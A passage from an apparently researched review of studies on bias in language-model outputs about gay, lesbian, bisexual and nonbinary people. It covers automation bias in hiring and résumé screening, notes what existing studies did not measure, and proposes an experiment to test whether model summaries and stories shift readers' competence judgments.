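Most of the decision tests also stop at the model's answer. Tamkin and colleagues say they did not measure how a model's answer changes a user's decision. They also warn about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice, and conclude that giving a person the final say is not a sufficient safeguard. Other researchers have directly studied how biased AI recommendations influence people who screen résumés, in a paper cited by *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026).

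None of the studies described here measured whether reading a model's output changes how competent people think gay, lesbian, bisexual or nonbinary people are. Readers in the study by Ghosal and colleagues guessed the speaker's identity, and respondents in the study by Ungless and colleagues said which outputs they found harmful. A change in hiring choices would not by itself show that readers had come to see a group as less competent. The German participants discriminated without any difference in average competence ratings, and someone who follows a model's advice may simply trust the model.

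Researchers could test this by adapting the German experiment. They could attach a model's summary of the applicant to the same email, vary how much of the summary is about identity, and compare both the hiring decisions and the competence ratings. They would need to measure participants' openness to nonbinary gender beforehand, because opposite reactions could again cancel out in the average.

For fiction, researchers would also have to ask readers separately about their own opinions and about what they think society's opinions are. GPT's story about Alex, the gifted painter whom the villagers shun, might persuade a reader both that nonbinary people are talented and that everyone else looks down on them.
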